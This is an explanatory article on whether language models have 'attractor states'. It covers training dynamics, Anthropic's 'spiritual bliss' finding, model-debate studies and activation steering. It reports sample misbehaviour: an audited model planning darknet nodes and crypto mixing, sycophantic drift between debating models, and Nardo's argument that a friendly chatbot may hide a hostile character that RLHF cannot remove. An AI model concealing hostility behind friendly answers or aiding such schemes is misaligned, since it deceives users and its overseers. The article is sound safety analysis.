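# Attractor states in language models, and whether a stable harmful basin exists in weight space

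## Attractors, basins and the three processes in a language model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that predict how a text continues. People who study these models sometimes say that a model has an "attractor state", meaning either a character that the model keeps up across thousands of unrelated conversations or a pattern that a single long conversation falls into. The term comes from dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things change over time according to a rule. In discussions of AI safety, people often use it to express the worry that training could put a model into a harmful state that it will not leave.

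If a model keeps behaving badly, something may be pushing it back to that behavior whenever a disturbance moves it away, or it may be that nobody has tried to move it yet. Watching the model isn't enough to tell these cases apart, but a developer's correction would tend to wear off in the first and last in the second.

### State, attractor and basin

The *state* of a system is what one needs to know about it now to work out what comes next, and the *update rule* turns one state into the next. For a marble in a bowl, the state is its position and speed, and gravity, friction and the shape of the bowl supply the rule. A marble released anywhere inside the rim rolls about, loses speed and comes to rest at the bottom. If it is then flicked lightly, it comes back. The bottom is an *attractor*, which is a state, or set of states, that a process moves towards from many starting points and returns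 to after small disturbances. An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which the process ends there. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares this to a drainage basin, where all the surface water runs to the lowest point.

The mathematical definitions are more precise. *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), a chapter of university lecture notes, considers a map f applied repeatedly. A point belongs to the basin of a closed set A if, for every neighbourhood of A, there is a step after which the point's path stays inside that neighbourhood. For A to count as an attracting set, f must also map A onto itself, and A must be stable. Milnor's 1985 definition is less demanding in one respect, because neither of its two conditions covers what happens after a small disturbance. The first is that the points drawn to the set have positive measure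 (roughly, a starting point picked at random has some chance of ending there). The second is that no smaller closed set draws in practically all the same points. The response to small disturbances is the important part for a worry about harmful states, so the definition used here still requires a return after them.

An attractor can be a cycle as well as a single point. The steady swing of a pendulum clock is an attractor because the pendulum returns to it after a small disturbance.

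A system can also stay in one state without an attractor. A marble on a flat table rests wherever someone leaves it, and after a push it rests somewhere else. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl is also at rest, but the slightest touch makes it roll off. A *metastable* state lasts a very long time without being an attractor. For example, a shallow dent in a still table would be an attractor for a marble, but if the table never stops shaking, the marble eventually leaves the dent, though it may take years.

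The average time before a system escapes a well grows as e^(ΔU/D), where ΔU is the depth of the well and D is the strength of the noise. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) applies this well-known formula to language models. The exponential factor is about 150 when ΔU is five times D, and about 22,000 when it is ten times D. A modest difference in depth can therefore make a state last far longer, so a long stay is weak evidence that a state is a true attractor.

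Farid's paper, a single-author preprint from the company Leo AI, is useful mainly for its vocabulary. It condenses about 200 papers into a common set of terms and adds experiments on small models, run on an ordinary processor. Farid discloses that an AI assistant helped search the literature, draft the text, and write and run the code.

### Weights and training

A model's *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it computes. A large model has billions of them, and they start at random values. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual training sequence. In *pretraining*, developers train the model on large collections of text to predict each next piece. This produces a base model, which is generally not yet fit for practical use, and post-training then adapts it.

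*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a specific dataset. *Reinforcement learning*, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes how this works with human feedback. People rank several answers to the same prompt, a separate network learns to predict their rankings, and that network scores new answers from the model. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, under a constraint that keeps the updates from damaging its language ability.

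In each of these stages, training lowers a number called the *loss*. In pretraining, the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. If the model gave that text a probability of 50 percent, −log p is 0.69, and if it gave 1 percent, −log p is 4.6. In reinforcement learning, a low loss corresponds to a high reward. The loss measures fit to the data or to the reward, not harm, so a model that accurately predicts vicious text gets a low loss on that text.

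*Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. Each step computes the gradient at the current weights and moves all of them slightly in the opposite direction. The *learning rate* sets the size of the step.

### Three processes, three kinds of state

A language model involves three repeated processes, which Farid calls its three clocks. The term "attractor" can apply to each, but its meaning differs because a different thing changes in each process.

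| Process | What moves (the state) | One step | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing through the layers | Internal vectors, one for each piece of text | One layer adds its contribution | The weights and the input text |
| Training | The weights | One update by gradient descent | The design of the model |
| Generating text | The text so far | The model adds one piece of text | The weights |

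**Layers.** A model cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers according to the rule

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l)),

where x(l) stands for all the vectors after layer l. The function f first mixes in information from earlier tokens and then transforms each vector separately. Every layer has an f of its own. From the last layer the model reads off a score for each token in its vocabulary, some 50,000 of them in GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI that researchers still use for small experiments.

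**Training.** Here the state is θ, the complete list of weights, and the rule is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

with L the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the learning rate. The usual picture is a marble sliding through thick syrup down a landscape whose height is the loss. There is no momentum, only slope.

Farid uses an example with a single weight u and the loss L(u) = (u² − 1)²/4. The loss has two valleys, with floors at u = −1 and u = 1, and a hump between them at 0. Its slope at u is u³ − u. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at 0.5, the slope is −0.375, so the first step goes to 0.5375, and later steps approach 1. Every start between 0 and 3 ends at 1, and every start between −3 and 0 ends at −1. A start at exactly 0 does not move, like the marble on the upturned bowl. The two valley floors are therefore attractors, and the top of the hump is the border between their basins.

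Raising the learning rate η can stop a valley floor from being an attractor, even when the landscape stays the same. Once η passes 1, each step overshoots the floor by more than the last one did, and the weight ends up jumping back and forth between two values on either side of it. Near η = 1.6, the weight hops irregularly from one valley to the other. Whether a setting of the weights is an attractor therefore depends on the training procedure as well as on the shape of the loss.

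Farid trained a very small transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) with 56 learning rates and three random starts for each. Training worked in 144 of the 168 runs, and none of those 144 settled on a fixed point. With the smallest learning rates, the loss zigzagged from one step to the next while it slowly fell. Across all the runs, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction stayed slightly above the threshold where overshooting begins. The network had one block and a vocabulary of twelve symbols, so its measurements are a poor guide to the numbers in a large model. But the results show that a marble coming to rest is too simple a picture of training, even when the data never change.

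**Generation.** The state is the *context*, the whole text so far, including the user's words and the model's own. The model computes its scores for the next token, divides them by a number called the *temperature* and converts the results into probabilities. It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the new token joins the context:

s(n+1) = (s(n), y(n+1)),

with s(n) the context and y(n+1) the new token. Each output is part of the next input, which is what gives a conversation the chance to feed on itself. At a temperature close to zero the model always takes the top-scoring token. Higher temperatures let it stray more often, so temperature here has the role of the shaking table.

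The processes are nested. Generating each token requires a full pass through the layers, and so does computing each gradient. During training, though, the passes normally run on text from the training set rather than on the model's own continuations. Developers' redesign of a model from one version to the next is arguably a fourth process.

### Where the analogy is weak

Farid names a limit for each process. For the pass through the layers, the limit is that a model has only between 6 and about 100 of them, and the computation then stops. An attractor describes where a system ends up in the long run, and a hundred steps, each with a different rule, are hardly a long run. Researchers can still test whether nearby vectors move together or apart across the layers, but that is a finite-time substitute. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes purpose-built "Attractor Models", in which an ordinary network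 makes a first proposal and a solver then refines it towards a fixed point, a state that a further pass would leave unchanged. The model computes its next-token probabilities from that fixed point. Such a model is designed to settle at an equilibrium, which an ordinary stack of layers is not guaranteed to do.

In training, the rule itself changes while the process runs. Each update uses a different random batch of data, the mix of data may shift, and developers vary the learning rate on a schedule. These changes can also depend on the weights reached so far, because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. "The attractor of training" therefore has no clear meaning until the data, loss and schedule are specified. Weights that would be stable under one fine-tuning run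 may change under the next.

During generation, the context only grows, so a conversation never returns to an earlier state and, strictly speaking, cannot loop. When researchers say that a text has fallen into a loop, they mean that its most recent tokens repeat. For longer exchanges, they have to choose some summary of the text, such as its topic or tone, and look for regularities in that. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) warns that a cluster found this way may look stable in an undisturbed run even though it comes from random sampling or the wording of the prompt template. Researchers have to disturb the run to tell whether there is a basin.

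In a table of correspondences, Farid grades each analogy as proved, measured or conjectured, and the grade for basins differs between training and generation. For training, Farid cites the measured result that step size and batch size influence which minimum a network reaches. For generation, Farid lists as a conjecture the idea that some prompts lie in the basin of a repetition loop and others do not.

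### What one process implies about another

A chatbot that drifts into hostility over fifty exchanges has the same weights at the end as at the beginning, and a new conversation starts from a fresh context. If such drift happens from many openings and survives interruptions, there is good reason to speak of an attractor in generation, but the drift doesn't show what further training would do to the weights. Neither does hostility that is present from the first word of every conversation. No update rule acts on the weights between training runs, so they would stay the same whether or not they were in a basin.

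Two effects blur the separation without removing it. One is in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Farid cites work on a simplified transformer showing that a single layer can carry out the equivalent of one gradient-descent step on such examples. The model's behaviour changes much as it would after training, but only while the examples remain in its context. The second, more consequential effect occurs when developers use a model's output as training data, which can carry a pattern from its conversations into the weights of the next version. This still requires a training run, and whether the pattern lasts depends on how that training proceeds.

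An attractor in one process does not imply an attractor in another. The claim that a harmful model lies in a basin in weight space is about training, so only evidence about what happens when the weights change can support it.

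## Conversations that settle into a pattern

In May 2025 Anthropic released a system card for its model Claude Opus 4, a report on how it had tested the model before release. In one experiment, researchers connected two copies of the model, gave them a minimal prompt such as "You have complete freedom", and let them talk with no person taking part. Most of the conversations ended similarly, in what Anthropic called the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The name caught on and did much to popularize the word "attractor" in discussions of chatbots.

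### The spiritual bliss state

In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the two copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and their messages became spiritual or poetic. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. The copies drew on Buddhism and other Eastern traditions but almost never mentioned supernatural beings.

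Anthropic counted the words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" in all but one, about 54 times on average. Emoji use varied more, with 2,725 spiral emoji in one transcript and none in more than four-fifths of them.

The figure of 90 to 100 percent applies to the early turn towards philosophy. For the spiritual themes, the card gives no percentage, only the word "most". Retellings sometimes merge the two. For example, the forum note *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* reports that about 100 percent of open-ended conversations reach the bliss state.

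The ending also depended on whether the copies could stop the conversation. When they could, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but they typically hadn't reached the spiritual stage. Part of the bliss state may therefore come from making two polite models continue after they have run out of things to say.

Anthropic also saw the bliss state when Claude Opus 4 had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. In automated tests of alignment and corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction), about 13 percent of interactions entered the state within 50 turns. In one, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous reward-seeking. The model began with plans for darknet nodes and for mixing cryptocurrency to hide its origin, and ended with short Buddhist phrases about a gateless gate. According to the card, the state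 emerged without intentional training, other Claude models show it too, and Anthropic had observed no other comparable state.

An attractor has to draw a process in from many starting points and draw it back after small disturbances. The free conversations are weak evidence of the first, since they all began from much the same kind of invitation. The 13 percent is better evidence because those conversations began differently and the other party was pushing in another direction, but some 87 percent did not reach the state within 50 turns. The card has no direct evidence on disturbances. Anthropic does not describe interrupting two copies in the bliss state with an unrelated question and counting how often they drifted back.

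Scott Alexander (2025), in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, explains the state as a small bias that builds up. He supposes that Anthropic pushed Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious, and that this produced a character who is "kind of a hippie". The bias is too slight to show in an answer about flatworm genetics, but when two copies talk with nothing else to direct the conversation, each reply picks up the bias in the last message and adds a little to it. Jake Eaton also spoke of a feedback loop when he interviewed Anthropic's Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish for *Claude Finds God* (2025).

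A simple calculation shows when this kind of feedback produces an attractor. Let s(n) be how spiritual message n sounds on some scale. Suppose each reply keeps a fraction a of the previous message's tone and adds a small fixed amount b:

s(n+1) = a·s(n) + b.

If a is between 0 and 1, the tone approaches b/(1 − a) from any starting point, and any disturbance shrinks to a times its size at each turn. With b = 1, the tone settles at 2 if a = 0.5 and at 20 if a = 0.95. A user who keeps asking about flatworms in effect lowers a, so the same bias goes unnoticed. If a is 1 or more, the tone keeps rising until something else limits it. Alexander's explanation fits this mathematical model, but the card reports no measurement showing whether Claude's conversations behave this way.

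A reader of Alexander's essay suggested a different cause. Science fiction may contain a stock scene in which two wise machines meet and turn mystical, and both copies may be following that script. If so, a single copy asked to write both sides of the dialogue should produce the same ending. Another reader tried this once and got a dialogue that discussed consciousness and empathy but didn't turn mystical, which is weak evidence against the explanation.

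Before the card appeared, between about 2022 and 2024, people experimenting with tuned models used the word "attractor" for repetitive output, where a model keeps producing the same few phrases or stories. Cleo Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, cites preliminary evidence from a writer known as Janus that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model more likely, at each token, to fall into such a state. A commenter objected that the models Janus had documented were not trained that way. In later, more controlled work, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that when a model repeatedly paraphrases a text, the results end up alternating between two versions. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite that finding as background to a larger study of models talking to each other.

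### Debates between models

Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 disputed topics, such as school uniforms, zoos and the death penalty. Each debate opened with a neutral statement about its topic. They instructed one side to support a proposal and the other to oppose it. In *self-play* both sides were copies of one model, and in *mixed play* they were different models. Ko and Geiping report seven models in the abstract, but they name ten in the methods section and include eight in the main table of self-play results. One of the eight, Claude 4.5 Opus, debated only itself, and for only ten turns, because of the cost.

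To track the debates, the researchers converted each response into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then subtracted the average embedding for each topic, so that the result reflected a model's way of arguing more than the topic. They called the final response of a debate its endpoint.

In self-play, the debates began in a shared region, then moved toward a different area for each model. Ko and Geiping call these areas "attractor-like basins". The same broad pattern appeared when both sides had the neutral role of "discussant" and when the researchers used another embedding method. When they repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the endpoints were similar.

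Some of their measurements fit that name poorly. Conversations that start at different points in a basin should converge. The second column below shows how far apart a model's responses on different topics were at the end, divided by how far apart they were at the first turn. A value under 1 means they converged.

| Model | Spread across topics, last turn ÷ first turn | Distance of nearest rival ÷ own spread | Pull towards partner in mixed play |
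|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.63 | 1.05 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.87 | 1.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.31 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.48 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku | 1.49 | 1.31 | 0.27 |
| Nemotron | 1.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus | 2.59 | 0.84 | no mixed play |

Debates on different topics moved closer together in only three of the eight models, and ended further apart than they began in the other five. Ko and Geiping conclude that the regions are broad and still depend on the topic, and that self-play does not generally collapse to a single point.

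The score that Ko and Geiping use to show that the regions are separate also has a problem. It is the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation, and all eight models score between 1.50 and 4.08. But the average squared distance equals the spread of the model's own endpoints plus the average squared distance from their centre to the other model's endpoints. The score is therefore never below 1, and two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2.

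The table's third column gives the score that Ko and Geiping report in their appendix, which leaves out the automatic 1. For four models this score is below 1, so the nearest rival's endpoints are, on average, closer to the centre of the model's region than the model's own endpoints are. In all four cases the rival is Gemini Flash, whose endpoints are close together.

The separation looks clearer in the two-dimensional projection used for the plots. Even there, grouping the endpoints by model gives a silhouette score of only 0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 means compact, well-separated groups. Grouping them by topic gives −0.03. So the model affects where a debate ends more than the topic does, but the models' regions overlap a good deal.

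In mixed play, where two different models debate each other, most pairs ended closer together than when each model debated itself. Across 17 pairings, Ko and Geiping found that the distance between the two models' endpoints was 23.6 percent smaller on average. It fell by 68 percent for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, but grew by about 1 percent for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Averaging over topics before measuring the distance gives a mean reduction of 44 percent, which the researchers reject as an overstatement.

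The last column of the table shows how far each model moved towards its partner, measured along the line between their two self-play endpoints. A value of 0 means that the model ended where it does in self-play, and 1 means that it moved all the way to its partner's endpoint. Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27. In all five of its pairings, the partner moved further towards Haiku than Haiku moved towards the partner, though with Qwen the difference is within the margin of error. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, but the published list of pairings has it debating only GPT-4o mini, so the evidence that it is the most malleable model comes from a single partner. The models also moved off the line, but most of that movement was no larger than the ordinary variation between topics.

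Another language model rated the debates for traits such as agreement and flattery. Across all the conversations, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the closing turns, and the share of rebuttals fell from 0.16 to 0.06. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than other models did, and its partners began to do so too. GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite, debating school uniforms, began thanking each other for an inspiring exchange. One of the Claude self-play debates ended in lines such as "Stillness shared" and "Here", which resemble the bliss state even though the debate had a set topic.

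The models' positions did not all converge. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to drift towards neutral positions in mixed play, whichever side they had been told to take, but Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. GPT models told to oppose the proposal sometimes came to support it. Models with no assigned side settled at different levels of support and did not simply become more extreme. Vocabulary narrowed as the debates went on, while the similarity in meaning between a model's successive responses stayed flat or fell. Whether a conversation has reached an attractor can therefore depend on whether one measures its vocabulary or its meaning.

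The study did not test whether a model returns to its usual manner once the pressure stops. In mixed play, the partner influences the model throughout the debate, so the results measure only how far steady pressure displaces it. Other researchers have studied this kind of drift in models' internal activity and described an "Assistant Axis", a direction in activation space along which a model moves away from its usual character.

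### Informal experiments

Several people have posted their own experiments on the forum LessWrong. In the most extensive, from early 2026, two copies of each model talked to each other for 30 turns from each of five opening prompts. GPT-5.2 tended to start designing systems and protocols. Grok 4.1 Fast degenerated into strings of invented words and capital letters. Claude 4.5 Opus got stuck less than the others. With only five conversations per model, the results suggest tendencies but can't show how often they occur.

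The author then tried to stop GPT-5.2's habit. When asked to talk about climbing, the copies started normally but eventually fell into an endless loop. A system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) that forbade the habit also worked for a while, but by turn 22 the copies had built a full branching decision system. With both measures, the conversation stayed on climbing in three runs, though the copies analysed falls and failures like engineers. These trials come closer to a disturbance test than anything in Anthropic's card, because an instruction opposed the pattern and the pattern partly returned. But there were very few trials, and the instruction stayed in the context instead of being withdrawn.

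One commenter found the opening prompts, such as "Go wherever feels right", rather hippie-ish and suggested more clinical wording. The author replied that the climbing prompt had led GPT to a similar pattern. Another commenter doubted that the Claude 4.5 Opus runs had used the stated system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", because the copies seemed to know immediately that they were two AI instances. If they had been told this, their talk of machine consciousness would be less of a discovery.

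The starting point matters for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One commenter ran about 30 conversations between copies of it, using slightly different open-ended prompts. Most ended in repeated bullet points about some technological subject, and none turned mystical. Another commenter reported that when one copy already had a mystical persona, the pair reliably ended up talking about silence and sanctuary. If both reports are right, the same weights can produce at least two quite different endings, depending on the context.

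Someone else compressed the transcript files as a crude measure of repetition, since repetitive text shrinks more. Files from most of the leading commercial models talking to themselves shrank by a factor of about 9 to 15, and the most repetitive model's file shrank by a factor of 57. Files of two different models talking to each other shrank by a factor of only 3 or 4. This fits the idea that two copies of a model amplify their shared bias, while two different models partly cancel each other's biases. The comparison is rough because a long file of similar conversations compresses better than a short one.

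The length of a model's context window may also affect how firmly it gets stuck in repetition. One commenter fed a very small model, with 135 million parameters, its own output for up to 100,000 tokens at a temperature of 0.5. With a window of 64 tokens, the model kept escaping from repetition, but with 256 it collapsed into repetition by about token 15,000 and never recovered. A longer window holds more of the repeated text, which makes further repetition more likely.

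A separate LessWrong experiment looked for attractors by giving DeepSeek-V3 1,000 long conversations from a public dataset, then asking the model which part of it felt "most alive". The answers fell into five clusters, and a simple statistical model could predict the cluster from the original conversation fairly well (an agreement score of 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Commenters suspected that the peculiar question was largely responsible for the clusters and proposed repeating the test with a plainer one. The subject matter also contributed, since about a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic and one cluster consisted of sensual language. The experiment took a single answer from each conversation and didn't follow any of them over time, so its clusters are better described as kinds of response than as attractors.

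### The hostile character as an attractor

The patterns described so far are more strange or tedious than dangerous. In a 2023 post, Nardo makes the more alarming claim that a chatbot's friendly character tends to collapse into a hostile one as a conversation goes on, and does not recover.

In Nardo's argument, a language model predicts text using a weighted mixture of characters who might be speaking, and each new line shifts the weights. A prompt that describes a friendly assistant fits both a character who is friendly and one who is only pretending to be. Nardo calls them the "luigi" and the "waluigi", after the Nintendo hero and his scheming counterpart.

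Nardo gives several reasons to expect the pretender in the mixture. Texts that state a rule often go on to show somebody breaking it. Once a model has inferred a character's traits, specifying the opposite traits takes very little extra information. And stories tend to pair their heroes with characters who are their opposites.

A kind remark doesn't rule out a hostile character, who could be feigning kindness, but a single hostile remark permanently rules out a sincerely kind one, who would never make it. Nardo concluded that the mixture can collapse only to the hostile character, and that it will do so in any long enough conversation.

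As evidence, Nardo cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which became rude or rebellious in several published conversations in early 2023. Nardo never saw it switch back. But the examples came from a list of Bing behaving badly, which was less likely to include conversations that briefly went wrong and then recovered.

Numbers help to show where the argument fails. Suppose that at the start the model gives 90 percent probability to a sincere character and 10 percent to a hostile one, and that the hostile character slips, by saying something openly hostile, in 20 percent of its turns. After n turns without a slip, the probability of the hostile character is

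h(n) = 0.1 × 0.8ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8ⁿ).

After ten clean turns, this probability is about 1.2 percent, so friendly behaviour is evidence of sincerity, though each turn provides only a little. But a single slip raises the probability to 100 percent, as Nardo says.

If the model writes the conversation itself, drawing each turn from the mixture, the chance of a slip on the first turn is 10 percent of 20 percent, or 2 percent. If that turn is clean, the hostile share drops to about 8.2 percent, and the chance of a slip on the next turn drops to about 1.6 percent. These chances shrink so quickly that the share of runs containing a slip approaches but never passes 10 percent, the hostile share at the start. After ten turns, about 8.9 percent of runs have slipped.

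An ideal predictor that generates its own text therefore behaves as though it had picked a character at random before the first turn and kept to it. A conversation that enters the hostile state stays there, but other conversations do not drift toward it. Commenters on the post made this objection with their own toy examples, and Nardo conceded that they were probably right about the mathematics.

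Real models are not ideal predictors, and some commenters thought that the claim still holds for them because their memory is limited. A model that sees only the last ten turns cannot lower the hostile probability below 1.2 percent, however long the conversation has been friendly. The chance of a slip stays at about 0.24 percent per turn, so a slip will eventually happen, after about 420 turns on average. This effect weakens quickly as memory grows. If the model sees the last fifty turns and the other numbers stay the same, the average wait is about three million turns.

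Forgetting can also work in the other direction. A hostile character that slips in only 20 percent of its turns has roughly an 11 percent chance of going any given ten turns without a slip. A model with a ten-turn memory would then have no hostile remark in its memory, and its estimate would go back to 1.2 percent. This return is ruled out only if the character stays openly hostile after its first slip, as one of the commenters assumed.

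Errors of other kinds might push a conversation into hostility at a steady rate. Suppose the chance of falling into the hostile character is 1 percent per turn and nothing ever leads out again. The share of conversations that have turned hostile after 100 turns is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent, and it goes on rising towards 100. If a hostile conversation instead has a 5 percent chance per turn of returning to the friendly character, the share levels off at

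0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 17 percent.

With a return chance of 0.1 percent, it would level off at 91 percent. So Nardo's conclusion depends on the rate of return being much lower than the rate of falling in. The one-way argument about evidence doesn't establish that, because it is about an ideal reader who is certain that characters never change.

Fiction does not guarantee this. Commenters pointed out that villains reform, that apparent traitors turn out to have been working for the good side, and that authors often write inconsistent characters. Others replied that stories more often reveal a hero to be false than a villain to be good, so the rates of switching in each direction may well be unequal. One commenter expected the problem to fade as models trained on more conversations in which an AI assistant makes a small mistake and corrects itself. Such training would make models return to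 the friendly character more often and give that character a basin of its own.

Nardo accepted part of this in the comments and wondered whether "attractor" was the wrong technical word. The point was that the friendly character strengthens slowly and can weaken again, while the hostile one can take over in a single token and then stay. Nardo also withdrew the claim that the collapse is inevitable. The revised claim is that a friendly conversation could end up in any of the states that conversations rarely leave, which include the hostile characters and repeating the same word forever.

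Nardo doesn't report how often hostile conversations recover, so this crucial rate is unknown. Later observations mostly show drift away from hostility. In Anthropic's example, the model started by helping with a criminal scheme and ended up writing Buddhist verse, and Ko and Geiping's debates became more agreeable as they went on. Neither Anthropic nor Ko and Geiping were looking for concealed hostility, and a model hiding its hostility would also sound agreeable. Even so, if ordinary conversations regularly collapsed into open hostility, one would expect some sign of it in 200 transcripts of 30 turns each.

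### The same patterns and the weights

The models were not trained during these conversations, so how hard a pattern was to leave within a conversation may not indicate how hard it would be to remove by training.

The LessWrong post comparing GPT-5.2 and Grok also gives some idea of how training changes the patterns. The developers of OLMo, a family of open models, publish weights from intermediate stages of training, so the post's author could run the same kind of conversation at each stage. Early in fine-tuning, the copies repeated bullet points about safety policy. Later in fine-tuning, they discussed real topics but repeated the same paragraphs to each other. After the next stage, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, the conversations became more varied. Towards the end of reinforcement learning, four out of five had turned into sparse, Zen-like exchanges. The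 pattern that conversations settle into therefore depends on the weights and can change within a single training sequence. The author did not test whether a model trained out of one pattern returns to it with further training, and a claim about a basin in weight space would need that test.

Nardo's post argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback cannot remove hostile characters that are good at pretending, because they give the same pleasing answers as the sincere character and earn the same rewards. A commenter replied that equal rewards give the hostile character no advantage either, because training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded text, and a character that never affected the text gains nothing.

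If Nardo is right that the training signal is the same for both characters, training would leave the hostile character in the model but wouldn't restore it if something else weakened it. The character would be like a marble on a flat table rather than in a bowl. A hostile character could therefore survive a great deal of training without a basin in weight space.

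## What keeps a character stable while the weights are fixed

While a chatbot is answering, the only things that change are the text and the vectors the model computes from it, called *activations*. If a character resists disturbance within a conversation, the resistance must come from how the layers process activations or from how the accumulated text affects the next reply.

### Directions in activation space

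An activation usually has thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose a model produces the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3) when it answers as an ordinary assistant, and (0, −2) and (2, 0) when it plays a pirate. The averages are (5, 2) and (1, −1). Subtracting the pirate average from the assistant average gives (4, 3), which points from pirate to assistant. Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (0.8, 0.6).

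Researchers measure how far an activation lies along this direction by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The activation (2, 1) scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. The assistant average scores 5.2 and the pirate average 0.2, so (2, 1) is nearer the pirate end. Researchers can also *steer* a model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it runs. If this changes the model's behaviour, the direction is not merely correlated with that behaviour.

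### Layers that correct disturbances

Models usually keep writing coherent text when researchers steer them, which suggests that later layers repair some of the disturbance. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) looked for this repair in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B.

They took an activation x from ordinary text and drew a circle through it, centred on the origin:

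γ(θ) = |x| (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ).

Here |x| is the activation's length, x̂ is its direction and u is another direction at right angles to it. The point at 0° is the original activation, and the point at 180° is its exact opposite. The researchers passed the whole circle through one or more layers and measured how far apart neighbouring points ended up. Where the layers put neighbouring points closer together, a small disturbance ends up smaller than it would elsewhere. The researchers call such a region a basin. When u was chosen at random, neighbouring points ended up furthest apart at about 90° on either side of the activation, which gives a rough idea of how wide these basins are.

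When the circle passed through two activations from ordinary text, a ridge of strong stretching usually separated them, so each had its own basin. Artificial activations with similar statistics tended to share one basin. In three of the models, the height of the ridge alone distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.94 to above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The evidence for correction comes from inserting artificial activations partway through a model. Natural activations normally grow a little at each layer, but the artificial ones shrank at many layers. After several more layers, they were growing at close to the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues infer that the model had moved them into regions that ordinary text occupies. But an activation can return to a natural region other than the one it started in. A push could move it from one character's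 region into another's, and the text would still be coherent.

A refusal showed similar persistence in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Finlayson and colleagues computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Along this direction they often found two basins, one containing the activations from compliant answers and the other those from refusals. They then asked the model "Why is the sky blue?" and steered the first token of its answer to the lowest point of the refusal basin, whereas the usual method applies a weaker push at every token. The model refused, and its activations for the following tokens mostly fell in the refusal basin without further steering. This was a single illustration, and they give no success rate. It is also unclear how much of the persistence came from the layers, because the model may have been continuing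 the refusal already in its context.

In a larger test, the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B from English towards Chinese on 10,000 tokens of web text. With a fixed push, tuned in advance, 8.2 percent of the model's top-scoring next tokens were still in other scripts. Adjusting each push to land at the bottom of a basin reduced this to 6.6 percent, and choosing the best strength for each token with hindsight would have reduced it to 3.9 percent. The basins therefore help to predict what steering will do, though the improvement over a well-tuned push is modest.

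*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) also reports that models absorb small disturbances. They absorbed disturbances less well along directions built from contrasting prompts than along mixtures of two such directions. Models may therefore correct a disturbance less when it has a clear meaning, as a change of character probably would.

### The Assistant Axis

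In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction in a model's activations that separates a chatbot's default character from the others it can play. They used three models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, they wrote five system prompts and combined each with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer played the role. They then averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the model's ordinary answers minus the mean of the averages for the fully played roles.

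The axis closely matches the direction along which the roles differ most, with evaluators and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. Steering towards the Assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that tell a model to play a harmful character. Steering away from it made the models more likely to claim human names and life stories. When steered very far in that direction, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, poetic prose, somewhat like Claude's in the bliss conversations.

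To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Messages that caused drift included emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests for a particular literary voice.

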